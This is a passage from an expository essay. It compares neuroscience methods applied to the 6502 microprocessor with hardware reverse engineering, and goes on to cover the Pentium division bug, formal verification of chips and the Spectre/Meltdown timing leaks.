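The first analysis used only the wiring. Its statistical model assumes that transistors belong to hidden groups, and that the probability that two are connected depends on their groups and the distance between them. A computer searches for the grouping that makes the actual wiring most probable. Jonas and Kording applied this to the part of the chip with the X and Y registers and the stack pointer. One group contained the clocked transistors, which hold stored bits. Two others consisted mostly of transistors with one terminal connected to ground, which invert a signal. Another controlled data transfer between the three registers and a shared set of wires.

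These groups correspond to real differences in function, but people who already knew the design supplied the names. In neuroscience, the same analysis would suggest several types of cell, whereas all 3,510 switches are the same physical type and differ only in where they sit in the circuit. The grouping also doesn't show how a register, an adder and a decoder together carry out an instruction.

Next came lesions, the electronic version of removing parts from the radio. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture. With 1,560 of the transistors disabled, none of the games did. Another 200 stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

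The designers of the 6502 finished it in 1975, six years before Donkey Kong existed, and made none of its transistors for a particular game. A neuroscientist with such results from a brain might still call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". A transistor that belongs to an adder or helps decode one instruction can seem specific to a game because only that game happens to use it while starting up. If only Pitfall began with a sum in decimal mode, for instance, the transistors for decimal correction would look like Pitfall transistors. That label would not generalise, because another game that used decimal mode would fail in the same way without them.

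The list of essential transistors could also depend on how they are disabled. Jonas and Kording disabled a transistor by forcing its input high, which kept the switch on. In a NAND gate, whose two switches sit in a row, the output then depends only on the other input. In a NOR gate, whose switches sit side by side, the output stays at 0 whatever the inputs are. If the switch had been stuck off instead, the NAND gate's output would have stayed at 1, and the NOR gate's output would have depended only on the other input.

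### Recording the transistors

The remaining methods treat the chip's activity like recordings from electrodes in a brain. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike", the term for a neuron's brief electrical pulse. Neuroscientists often plot a tuning curve, which shows how a neuron's spiking rate varies with a feature such as the angle of a line on a screen. Jonas and Kording did the same for transistors, using the brightness of the most recent pixel in Space Invaders as the feature.

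A few transistors were much more active at a certain pixel brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting that brightness. The pattern probably arises because the game passes through stages with different computations and different colours on the screen. A transistor that is active during one stage will therefore seem tuned to that stage's colours. The same could happen to a neuron that lies before, after or beside the real calculation.

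Jonas and Kording then looked at how 64 transistors behave together. Most pairs showed little or no correlation, but the transistors did not act independently. Shuffling their labels drastically changed the number that switched on together, which would have stayed about the same if they were independent. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation in groups of neurons, and have often hoped that it would reveal how neurons interact. The interactions on the chip are very simple and engineers know all of them, but they can't be identified from these statistics.

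Brain researchers also average activity over small regions, because an electrode or a scanner picks up the combined signal of many cells. Averaging the chip's activity in the same way produced rhythms that differed from region to region and looked much like real brain recordings. The strength of the oscillations fell with frequency, roughly following a power law. On the chip, this pattern is a by-product of millions of switching events, but in a brain many researchers would see it as a sign of self-organised criticality, a state at the border between order and disorder that a system reaches by itself. Jonas and Kording had expected sharper peaks because a clock drives the whole chip, and they conclude that a rich mixture of frequencies does not require a rich mixture of components.

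The regional signals also served for a test of influence called Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger. To test whether region X influences region Y, a researcher compares two formulas for predicting Y at time t:

- Y<sub>t</sub> = a<sub>1</sub>Y<sub>t−1</sub> + … + a<sub>20</sub>Y<sub>t−20</sub> + error
- Y<sub>t</sub> = c<sub>1</sub>Y<sub>t−1</sub> + … + c<sub>20</sub>Y<sub>t−20</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>X<sub>t−1</sub> + … + b<sub>20</sub>X<sub>t−20</sub> + error

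If the second formula predicts noticeably better, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. Jonas and Kording used the previous twenty steps, as in this example, and a version of the test that also accounts for the other regions. Despite the name, the test measures only whether X helps to predict Y. Two circuits that are active on alternate phases of the clock could predict each other well even if neither affected the other.

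The resulting map correctly showed that the decoder affects the status flags and that the registers affect the accumulator. But for Donkey Kong it also showed the two parts of the decoder communicating, although they work independently. For Pitfall it showed no influence of the accumulator on the registers, although the 6502's TAX instruction copies the accumulator into the X register. A researcher without the design could not tell which of the map's arrows were correct.

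The last method, non-negative matrix factorisation, used all 3,510 transistors at once. It approximates a large table of numbers, here with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, as the product of two much smaller tables. One lists a few typical time courses, and the other gives how strongly each transistor follows each of them. Jonas and Kording used six time courses and 100,000 moments. The full table has 351 million entries, more than 500 times as many as the two smaller tables, which have about 621,000 together.

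Two of the six time courses closely followed the two phases of the clock, and a third followed the signal that controls whether memory is read or written. The method found these real features of the 6502 from activity alone, but the researchers recognised them by comparing the time courses with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. They had also chosen the number of time courses by hand, picking six because it gave the most interpretable result. The short summary can't be used to work out what an output would have been under different conditions, such as what the accumulator would hold if the decimal flag had been 1.

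### How much the failure depends on the experiment

Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscience's standard methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not lead to an understanding of the processor. They also list reasons why the test was harder than it had to be. The simulator was too slow to run a game for long, and nobody had reconstructed the joystick circuits, so the data covered only the games starting up and left out much of what the chip can do. Starting a game also involves many computations at once. They think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, or if they had controlled exactly which instruction it was executing.

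In such an experiment, a researcher could disable each transistor in turn and compute 9 + 5 twice, first with the decimal flag at 0 and then at 1. Damage to the adder should spoil both results, while damage to the decimal correction should often spoil only the second. The transistors that spoil only the second result when disabled would form a small group with a job that someone could describe, and would very likely include the five missing from Nintendo's version of the chip. But to think of this experiment, the researcher would have to suspect that decimal mode exists.

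"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" makes a similar point about theory. Researchers who didn't know that processors contain adders would have little reason to look for one, but with that knowledge they could search for it directly. The paper also treats wiring diagrams as useful, since its whole simulation depended on one.

Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggests starting from the bottom instead. A researcher would set the voltages on one transistor and measure what it does, then do the same with small groups of transistors to discover the logic gates. The researcher would next identify circuits such as adders, and finally use the wiring diagram to see how they fit together. This should work on the 6502 because a gate responds much the same in isolation as in the chip. Benster is less sure about brains, since nobody knows what their modules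 are or whether they have this kind of hierarchy.

Other neuroscientists disputed the comparison itself. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, published in 2016 after a draft of the paper appeared online, Terrence Sejnowski calls it "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary from one occasion to the next, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and change their connections as they learn. A processor's programs are separate from its hardware, but Sejnowski says that in the brain "the software is the hardware". Anthony Zador, by contrast, says the paper expresses what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

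Sejnowski's last point applies to the three games. A brain's connections hold much of what it has learned, but studying the 6502's wiring won't reveal that one game has a gorilla that throws barrels, because that information is on the cartridge. So the experiment partly used the methods to look for something that was not in the chip. This doesn't explain why they also failed to find the adder, which is in the wiring.

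The neuroscientist Luigi Petrucco, in *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, gives a more specific explanation of why the methods did so badly. Engineers design a computer in layers and hide the inside of each layer from the ones above and below, so a game's programmer doesn't have to think about transistors. It would therefore be surprising if single transistors had much to do with events on the screen. Development and learning can't redesign one layer on its own. They gradually adjust all the parts according to how the whole system performs, and Petrucco suspects that this ties internal states more closely to the outside world. Neuroscientists have found cells that respond to a particular face, for example, and they can erase selected memories in animals. He thinks that trained neural networks resemble brains in this respect, and that this is why similar methods have had more success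 with them.

He presents this as a guess and asks readers whether anyone has argued it more rigorously. The layers in a real chip are also less separate than the argument implies. The 6502's overflow flag shares gates with its adder, and its undocumented opcodes reveal shortcuts in the decoder. Still, the results fit his account. Correlating transistors with pixels, which are several layers away, was misleading, while correlating them with the clock and the read-write signal, which belong to the chip's own level, gave correct answers. He thinks neuroscientists can find internal variables that track the world and can sometimes steer them, but can't thoroughly explain how a brain produces a given outcome.

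*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes replacing the chip with a trained network, which is just as easy to observe and manipulate and has units that work more like neurons. Lindsay also sees an advantage in not knowing how the network works, because people who know the right answer can mistakenly credit a method with leading them to it. This objection applies to both the named groups of transistors and the 25 known signals. Researchers would instead test an account of the network by using it to predict the results of new experiments, but if the predictions failed, they could not look up the right account. Trained networks also may not have a compact account, as Kording himself later argued together with Timothy Lillicrap.

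### Engineers who start from an unknown netlist

Professional hardware reverse engineers can get from a netlist to an understanding of a chip, although the 6502 experiment might suggest that nobody can. They look for stolen designs, hidden backdoors and security flaws in chips whose makers won't share the plans. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 publications, divides the work on a netlist into four steps: splitting it into parts, identifying what each part does, recovering the algorithm, and making sense of it in context.

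Much of this relies on knowing how engineers design circuits. The bits of one register usually load at the same moment, so storage elements that share a control wire probably belong together. A circuit that steps through a sequence of states has to compute each state from the previous one, so its wires form loops. An analyst can recognize an adder by its carries. In an eight-bit adder, changing the lowest bit of an input can alter all eight bits of the sum, but changing the highest bit can alter only the highest. The analyst can therefore try different inputs to find which wires carry the lowest and highest bits, even if the wires are unlabeled. Once the analyst suspects that a block is an adder, a program can prove or disprove that it matches one for every possible input.

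Reverse engineers have done this with commercial products. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023) studied an iPhone 7 chip that Apple calls Maggie. It is a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose gates and connections a manufacturer sets with a configuration file. They recovered its netlist and used it to work out the chip's secret signal-processing algorithm. According to Karadağ and colleagues, Klix's team traced simulations with real inputs by hand and also used a partly automatic method that turned the circuit's behaviour into a Python program. Enthusiasts have also used the Visual6502 netlist to explain parts of the 6502, including the overflow flag, though they knew what to look for from MOS Technology's manuals.

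A study of people doing such work shows how much a good starting hypothesis matters. In *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes*, Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2020) gave eight students a netlist of 4,653 components without names or module boundaries. The students had to find and remove a hidden watermark that identifies the design's owner, and only 54 of the components were relevant to this task. They had completed fourteen weeks of training and were given the publication that describes this kind of watermark, so they knew what they were searching for, as Jonas and Kording would have if they had set out to find an adder.

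Language models can now do part of the work. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) removed every name from a set of netlists and asked models to turn them back into the kind of text designers write, in which a counter appears as "counter + 1" instead of a chain of gates. Their system finds groups of storage elements that seem to belong together and extracts all the logic that determines each group's next value. Separate copies of a model rewrite these pieces. A proof program checks every rewrite against the original gates and rejects any that differ, and other copies of the model combine the pieces.

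A gate-by-gate copy would also pass the proof, so the researchers measured how many basic logical operations disappeared:

R = 1 − (logical operators in the new text) / (logical operators in the netlist)

A recovery counted as successful if the text was provably equivalent and R was above 60%. The system succeeded at least once in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and circuit, compared with 6 when the models received the whole netlist at once. The largest circuit the final version recovered had 4,909 gates, and it succeeded on that circuit in one run out of four. An earlier version recovered a circuit with 20,794 gates, a subset of Intel's 80386 processor.

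The researchers then cut two of the netlists in other ways, including by grouping closely connected gates. None of these methods worked, even when the pieces were of similar size and the proof program checked them. Efe and colleagues think their own cuts work because each piece contains everything that decides what some part of the circuit will do next. A piece with an arbitrary border may have no simple description even if the whole circuit does.

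To test whether the models were only recalling public designs, the researchers changed one such design in four places. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had recovered the original from the whole netlist in four of five attempts, but it produced only gate-level copies of the altered version. With the logic cut into pieces, a smaller model recovered the altered version in all three runs. The researchers knew the right answer but could still rule out that this answer had led the model to its result, which partly answers Lindsay's objection.

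The recovered text also helped a language model predict a circuit's behaviour. The model answered 19 questions about how one small controller behaves, using descriptions that ranged from raw gates to the designer's own text. It answered 44% correctly with descriptions close to the gates and at least 82% once R reached 40%. All the descriptions specify exactly the same behaviour, so the gain came from their form. The test covered only one circuit and one model, but it supports the requirement that an explanation be short enough to reason with.

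Reverse engineering has clear limits, though. Karadağ and colleagues found in their survey that nobody has automated the entire process, that almost all published methods assume an error-free netlist, and that experts still do the final step by hand. They could reproduce the main results from only seven of the 30 released sets of tools and data. *RTLREX* (2026), another attempt to recover designers' text, also describes reliable recovery across varied circuits as an open challenge.

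An analyst also has to know what each component does. Efe and colleagues gave every type of gate in a small circuit a false label, so that an AND gate might be labelled OR. They used simulation to rule out as many interpretations of the labels as they could, but 379 remained. They could prove a recovered text correct under any one interpretation, but could not prove that the interpretation was the true one.

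These results narrow down why the analysis of the 6502 failed. The netlist contained enough information for people with suitable methods to recover the adder and the registers. Those methods depend on facts about design that have no established equivalent for brains: rows of similar circuits handle numbers, storage is separate from logic, and a few known types of gate perform every operation.

### Training and scoring methods on the chip

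Jonas and Kording had proposed that researchers use the chip to develop better methods. Wang and Kording (2022) did this in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, where they asked whether a program could learn to recognise, from recordings alone, which transistors act on which.

For this they needed the correct answers, and the netlist was not enough. It lists which terminals share a wire, but current can flow either way between two of a transistor's three terminals, so the list doesn't settle which transistor drives which. They therefore ran the simulation, changed transistor i at a chosen moment, and compared every other transistor j with an undisturbed run:

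effect of i on j = average of |x<sub>j</sub> after changing i − x<sub>j</sub> without the change|

If the effect was above zero within the next half clock cycle, transistor i counted as a cause of transistor j. In the first stretch of Donkey Kong, this gave about 300 causal pairs among some 36,000. A transistor's influence also changed over time, because what a switch can affect depends on the state of the switches around it. Transistor 452 affected hardly any others at one moment and many a little later. One fixed map of influences, like those from the Granger test, could not have been right for the whole run.

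Wang and Kording trained a neural network on recordings from half of the transistors during Donkey Kong, and tested it on the other half and on the other two games. They scored each method by average precision. A method scores 1 if it ranks all true causes above all other pairs. Ranking pairs at random gives a score close to the share of pairs that are true causes, which was under 1% in that first stretch.

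| Game | Correlation | Granger causality | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey Kong | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Pitfall | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Space Invaders | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

The low scores for Granger causality quantify the doubts about the earlier map of regions, although this test involved pairs of single transistors. The trained network did about four times as well, and what it learned carried over to new games. But it still made many mistakes, and even a perfect list of causes would not show what the transistors compute. It also learned from thousands of experiments with known answers, and no such collection exists for most brains.

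### Wiring diagrams of a worm and a fly

Biologists have nearly complete wiring diagrams of a few nervous systems. Jonas and Kording remark that the 6502 is closer in scale and specialisation to the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* than to a mouse. The worm has 302 neurons, and John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published their connections in 1986. Their diagram did not lead to a simulator like the one for the 6502. Every switch in the chip follows the same known rule, but the worm's diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, and doesn't always show whether it excites or inhibits.

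Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues measured these effects directly in a study published in *Nature* in 2023. They activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light, recorded the responses of the others, and collected data on 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals did not spread as models based on the wiring predicted. Part of the difference came from signalling molecules that travel between neurons without a direct connection, and so do not appear in the wiring diagram. The measured map also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

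Predictions from wiring have worked better in parts of the fruit fly's brain. Researchers completed a diagram of the whole brain, with nearly 140,000 neurons, in 2024. Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated it that year, using the number of connections between each pair of neurons, an estimate of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the same simple rule for every neuron. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which others respond to taste and are necessary for the fly to start feeding. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the connections of 64 types of cell from the diagram and adjusted the cells' other properties until the model could detect motion. Its activity then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The researchers had to supply the purpose of the circuit,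 which they knew from decades of experiments and could not have learned from the wiring.

In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the general problem using pairs of artificial networks with identical wiring but different properties in their individual neurons. When they trained one network to match its partner's output, its internal activity was often still quite different. When they also trained it to match recordings from a small number of the partner's neurons, the activity of the other neurons usually matched too.

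## Unexpected behaviour in fully documented chips: the Pentium division error and Spectre

Chipmakers never have to recover a netlist, because they wrote it. Intel's engineers had every design file for the Pentium, a 3.1-million-transistor processor released in 1993, and knew what each circuit was for. Intel still sold the chip for more than a year before the public learned that it sometimes gave wrong answers when dividing. Ken Shirriff's *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) takes its title from the cost of replacing the chips.

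### A division that goes wrong

In school long division, each step finds one digit of the quotient, subtracts that many times the divisor and multiplies the remainder by ten. The Pentium does the same in base 4, so each step yields two bits of the quotient. Intel's previous processor, the 486, produced one bit per step and took about twice as long.

Picking the right digit is the slow part, so the Pentium looks it up in a table with 2,048 entries, using only the first few bits of the remainder and the divisor. A digit chosen this roughly may be slightly too high, so the method allows negative digits to correct it. Each digit can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. In decimal, someone who wrote 3 as the first digit of 29 could make the second digit −1, because 30 − 1 is 29.

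There is a limit to how much later digits can make up. The most they can supply is 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + …, which comes to 8/3. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, gives the rule for one step:

- next remainder = 4 × (remainder − digit × divisor)

The remainder must never exceed 8/3 of the divisor in size. Once it does, the division can't recover, though Edelman notes that many people thought the method could correct any wrong digit.

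The best-known failure is 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. The chip first scales both numbers by powers of two to lie between 1 and 2, giving about 1.000365 and 1.4999995. Coe works through the division in base 4 in *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug* (FDIV is the division instruction). In decimal, the steps are as follows.

| Step | Remainder | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00037 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.99854 | −1 |
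| 3 | −1.99415 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.97662 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.90647 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.62589 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.50358 | −1 |
| 8 | 3.98568 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.94271 | 2 (flawed chips: 0) |

The limit for this divisor is just under 4, so the remainder at step 9 is within it and the digit should be 2. But the flawed table has a 0 there, so the chip subtracts nothing, multiplies by 4 and gets 15.77086. Its remainder register only covers values from −8 to 8, so the number wraps round to −0.22914, which is 16 less. The division then continues normally from the wrong remainder.

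The correct quotient is 1.333820449136, and a flawed Pentium gives 1.333739068902. The lost 16 accounts for the whole difference. After nine steps, it lowers the scaled quotient by 16 / (1.4999995 × 4<sup>9</sup>). Undoing the scaling doubles this to 0.00008138, and 1.33382045 − 0.00008138 = 1.33373907, which matches the flawed result. Multiplying the wrong quotient by the divisor gives 4,195,579 instead of 4,195,835, which is exactly 256 too low.

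This is an explanation in the same sense as "it multiplies before it adds". It identifies one table entry from which anyone can work out the wrong answer digit by digit. It also lets us predict what would happen if the inputs were changed. If a program multiplies both numbers by 15/16 before dividing, the quotient stays the same, but the divisor moves to a column of the table with no missing entries. Coe, two other outsiders and Intel's engineers used this principle to build a software patch that checks each divisor and rescales the dangerous ones.

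### Tracing the error from outside Intel

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, discovered the error by accident. His *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011) describes a project to add up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. In June 1994, one of his totals disagreed with a published value. He spent the summer searching about 3,000 lines of his own code and found a fault in his compiler, which he thought was the cause. On 4 October, after he had fixed this fault, a Pentium and a 486 gave different sums.

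Nicely narrowed the difference down to a single pair of primes by repeatedly halving the range of numbers. The Pentium's value for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441 was wrong after the eighth significant digit. He then changed one thing at a time. The error persisted on a second Pentium with a different motherboard, in another programming language and in a spreadsheet. A 486 with the same type of data bus divided correctly. The error went away when he switched off the Pentium's floating-point unit, the part that handles numbers with fractions.

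Switching off the unit was a lesion, and Nicely learned far more from it than Jonas and Kording learned from their lesions of the 6502, because he was testing a single operation and knew the right answer from another machine. After a third Pentium, on display in an office supply shop, gave the same wrong result, he was certain that the chip was at fault. Intel's engineers had already found the problem in their own tests around May or June and had quietly prepared a corrected version.

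Coe, a chip designer at another company, worked out much of the divider's design from its errors. An enthusiast, Andreas Kaiser, had run about 25 billion random reciprocals on a Pentium and posted the 23 that failed. Coe wrote these numbers in binary and found that most shared a pattern that could shift by powers of four, which suggested that the chip produced two bits per step. Because the errors were so rare, he also suspected that the chip stored the remainder in a form that designers use to avoid waiting for carries.

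In this format, the chip stores the digits and the carries of a sum as two separate numbers. In decimal, 58 + 67 would become 15 and 110, which can be added later to get 125. Coe knew from experience that long runs of 1s in the same places in both numbers arise only after a very specific series of steps. He simulated such a divider and predicted that the Pentium would get 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 wrong. He didn't own a Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop to try it. Multiplying the chip's answer by 3,145,727 should have given back 4,195,835, but the result was off by 256.

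At that point Coe could predict which divisions would fail, but he didn't know why. His simulation detected the conditions for an error one step too early, and he had to enter the size of the error by hand. He could not think of any design mistake that would have such odd effects. He understood only in December, when he read Intel's report about the missing table entries and saw that his conditions always led to one of those entries on the following step. Replacing his conditions with the real flaw made his program simpler.

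### Why so few divisions fail

Five of the 2,048 entries in the Pentium's division table were wrong, or about one in 400. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, gives the error rate as only one in 9 billion random divisions at double precision (about sixteen digits).

Edelman explains the gap by following the remainder from one table entry to the next. To look up each digit, the chip estimates the remainder by adding only the top bits of the two stored numbers, so the estimate can be up to a quarter too low. A division can reach a missing entry only from the entry directly below it. To go on to the missing entry, it must have reached that lower entry from the very top of the region for −1 or −2, and nearly all the bits that the estimate leaves out must be 1s. Some of those bits come from the divisor, and Edelman uses this to give a new proof of Coe and Peter Tang's result that the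 fifth to tenth bits after the divisor's binary point must all be 1.

The first four bits must also match one of five patterns out of the sixteen possible. Together, these conditions hold for about one divisor in 205, and even those divisors give correct results with most dividends. The necessary runs of 1s take several steps to build up, so the error can't occur before the ninth step. The first eight digits are always right, so even the worst errors are small. The example fails at the earliest possible step, and its error is about the largest known.

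Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold a competing processor, claimed it could affect customers every few days, because the numbers in spreadsheets are not random. Nicely thought IBM exaggerated. For five years, his workplace kept two computers with flawed chips in public use and offered a reward to anyone who found an error that wasn't contrived, but nobody collected it.

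### What the silicon showed

Intel said that a script had omitted a few entries while transferring the table to the chip. Thirty years after the error was discovered, Shirriff examined the table under a microscope and worked out every entry from the positions of the transistors. He found that 16 entries were missing, 11 of which do no harm because no division ever reaches them.

The 16 missing entries lie along a boundary, a pattern that a copying error is unlikely to have produced. Because the chip's estimate of the remainder can be too low, a designer has to lower some of the boundaries between digits by 1/8. The upper edge of the region for the digit 2 should not be lowered, but in the Pentium's table it was. Pratt had suspected this from the chip's outputs alone. He had also guessed that the table had been compressed into six columns, but the silicon shows that it hadn't.

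Shirriff suspects that the "script" was the program that calculated the table, and that the mathematical mistake was in that program. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, wrote instead in a book that managers wanted a smaller table and engineers shrank it, relying on a faulty proof. Shirriff doubts this, partly because the engineers could have removed eight unused rows from the table. The table's contents are now known, but the chip doesn't record how the mistake came about.

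It is clear which table entry was wrong, but the transistors that caused the error can't be singled out. The table's circuit has 112 rows of transistors in use, and a single row can fill in dozens of entries at once. In the corrected chip, Intel put a 2 in every unused entry. This removed the jagged boundary, so the new circuit needs only 74 rows, all completely different from the old ones.

The Pentium had a circuit that tested this table by stepping through all the entries and calculating a checksum, which would almost certainly reveal a manufacturing defect. The flawed chips passed because their tables contained exactly what Intel had intended.

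### Proofs that cover every input

Ordinary testing was unlikely to find such a rare error. In 2009, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues pointed out in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that two 80-bit numbers have 2<sup>160</sup> possible combinations. Before a chip exists, engineers can only simulate it, and Intel's simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles per second. A long division took 39 cycles on the Pentium. At three cycles per second, each would take 13 seconds to simulate, and nine billion would take about 3,700 years on one simulator.

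Formal verification replaces these trials with a mathematical proof that a circuit meets its specification for all inputs. Intel's main method for arithmetic is symbolic simulation. Engineers feed the circuit variables such as a and b instead of 0s and 1s, and each gate combines its inputs into a formula. The two gates that add a pair of bits output "a XOR b" and "a AND b". A program then checks that these formulas always agree with the specification. One run covers all four combinations of a and b, or every input of an eight-bit adder like the 6502's.

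For multiplication, the formulas become too large for this, so people divide the proof into parts. *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016) describes a circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Symbolic simulation checks each stage separately. A theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments, then confirms that the stages together compute A × B + C.

A proof about division can show that a single step always leaves a suitable remainder for the next. For the Pentium, this means checking the 8/3 limit. Edelman mentions a program by Randal Bryant that checks division tables in this way. Such a program must account for which entries a division can reach, or it may reject a table that works.

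Intel funded academic research on these methods before 1994 and set up its own research group in early 1995. O'Leary reports that the group had verified the whole floating-point unit of the Pentium Pro, the Pentium's successor, by 1998. Product teams began using the methods in 1999, with the Pentium 4. According to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021), Intel has formally verified all the data paths in the execution units of its Core processors since 2005, along with most of the arithmetic in its Atom and graphics chips. AMD, IBM and Centaur have used similar approaches.

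On the Core i7, Kaivola's team went further and used proof as the main way to check the execution cluster, the part of a processor that does the calculations. They covered more than 2,700 internal operations in about twenty person-years and dropped the usual large-scale random testing of that part. Three bugs still got into the first manufactured chips, fewer than in any other part of the design, and Intel fixed them before production. Testing of the whole chip had already caught two other bugs that the proofs missed.

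In two of these five cases, the team hadn't finished the relevant proof in time. In the other three, the specification was wrong or incomplete. In one of those three, the execution cluster correctly followed an internal agreement with the memory system, but the agreement led to the wrong error signal. The Pentium's checksum had failed for much the same reason. O'Leary calls clear specifications "more valuable than gold" and says people can write them for arithmetic. For much of the rest of a chip, they have only English text, tables and diagrams.

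It is less clear whether a proof explains an output. If someone asks why a verified chip gives 1.33382045 for the division above, the proof supports the answer that the chip always returns the correct quotient, which here is 1.33382045. That is like the schoolteacher's answer about the calculator, with a much better reason to believe it. It also covers some what-if questions, because anyone can work out the correct quotient for a different dividend. But it would also be true of a 486, which divides by another method, so it doesn't describe what in this chip produced this output.

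How much more a proof provides depends on how people built it. When a program compares two formulas, the result may be only a yes. The parts people write are more informative. O'Leary's multiplier proof includes a description of what each stage contributes to the product. The Core i7 proofs needed about 800 invariants, statements that are always true of the circuit, and Kaivola and colleagues describe finding them as "something of a black art". An engineer who knows why an invariant holds understands something about the chip that isn't in the netlist.

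### Secrets in the timing

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two related flaws that let one program learn data belonging to another. The flaws depend on two techniques that make processors fast, which textbooks had explained for decades, and don't involve any wrong calculation.

The first is caching. Fetching data from main memory can take a couple of hundred clock cycles, so a processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Reading a copy takes only a few cycles and gives the program the same data.

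The second technique is speculation. A program often has to check a condition before it continues, and the data for the check may be slow to arrive. Instead of waiting, the processor predicts the outcome, usually from what happened before, and starts on the instructions that would follow. This saves time if the prediction was right; otherwise, the processor discards the results and restores its registers, as if those instructions had never run.

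When a processor discards the results of instructions that should not have run, it doesn't restore the cache. Those instructions may already have fetched data, and which data they fetched can depend on a secret value. Later reads will then be faster or slower depending on that value, so a program that times its own reads may be able to infer the secret. Spectre exploits wrong predictions, while Meltdown exploits the fact that some processors briefly passed on protected data before enforcing the rule against accessing it.

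The specification that programmers rely on describes what each instruction does to registers and memory, but not how long the instruction takes or what the cache contains afterwards. HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, says the leaks use channels that are invisible at the level of the instruction set. A chip could therefore have a complete proof of correctness and still leak. Bar Kama and Kaivola make the same point about functional correctness, since the processor discards the forbidden results before a program can read them directly.

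The 6502 has no cache and no speculative execution, so its programmers could count in advance how many cycles a routine would take. On a modern processor, the time depends on what the chip has done recently, including work it discarded. A particular read may take 200 cycles simply because the data was not in the cache, but people usually don't ask why because they don't regard the time as part of the output.

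Meltdown potentially affected nearly every Intel processor since the Pentium Pro, introduced in 1995. It went unnoticed for about 22 years, even though cryptographers had shown by 2005 that cache timing could reveal encryption keys. In 2017, several groups outside the chipmakers independently discovered the new flaws. The leaks followed from designs the chipmakers had in full, much as Turing's surprises followed from facts he already had.

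Anyone who saw the Pentium error could recognise it as a failure, because the manual specified accurate division and a second computer gave a different answer. Spectre and Meltdown produced no wrong answer to compare with a right one, because the specification left out the behaviour that mattered. The engineers' knowledge of the design was still very useful once they knew what to look for. Bar Kama and Kaivola note that the usual rule for reading memory does not specify what data should come back when a read is forbidden, and they cite a finding that returning a dummy value in such cases is enough to block leaks like Meltdown. Spectre is harder to remove because processors need prediction for speed.

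### Looking for leaks without a specification

Bar Kama and Kaivola then searched another Intel processor for places where the specification left a result open. In slides for the paper, they ask how one can "catch a problem without a specification". They decided to check only that a result depended solely on the operation's own inputs, which they could do without knowing what the result should be.

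Symbolic simulation suits this because it gives every piece of data a name. In one illustration, an operation combines two eight-bit numbers in a sixteen-bit circuit, and the specification covers only the lower eight bits of the result. To save power, the chip stops the clock for the upper half, which still holds data from an earlier operation. That data can appear in the upper half of the new result. A correctness test ignores those bits, but the simulation shows a name there that belongs to neither input, and engineers can trace it to the circuit that kept the old data.

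The researchers examined about 2,000 operations. For 10.6% of them, the specification left at least part of the result undefined, and 2.2% failed the check. In about two months, they found several previously unknown ways for data to leak inside the chip, which Intel dealt with before the processor went on sale. These leaks resemble the 6502's undocumented instructions because in both cases designers had saved resources wherever the specification allowed any result.

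This check covered one part of the processor and did not measure timing. Other researchers were still finding leaks of the Spectre family in 2025. In January, a team from Georgia Tech and Ruhr University Bochum described two in recent Apple processors, which predict the address or even the value of data before it arrives from memory. In September, a group at ETH Zurich showed that a virtual machine, like those customers rent from cloud companies, could read data from the program hosting it. The affected chips included five generations of AMD processors.

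Some researchers now write the missing part of the specification, a leakage description, which states what a chip may reveal through its timing and other side effects. Programmers can use it to keep secrets out of those channels, and verifiers can use it to test whether the hardware complies. *Pantomime*, by Webbers, Schenck and colleagues, says that existing proofs of compliance often rely on computationally demanding automatic solvers, which offer little help when a proof fails. An engineer may then learn that the chip does not match its description and still have to work out why.

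## Circuits found by automated search instead of human design

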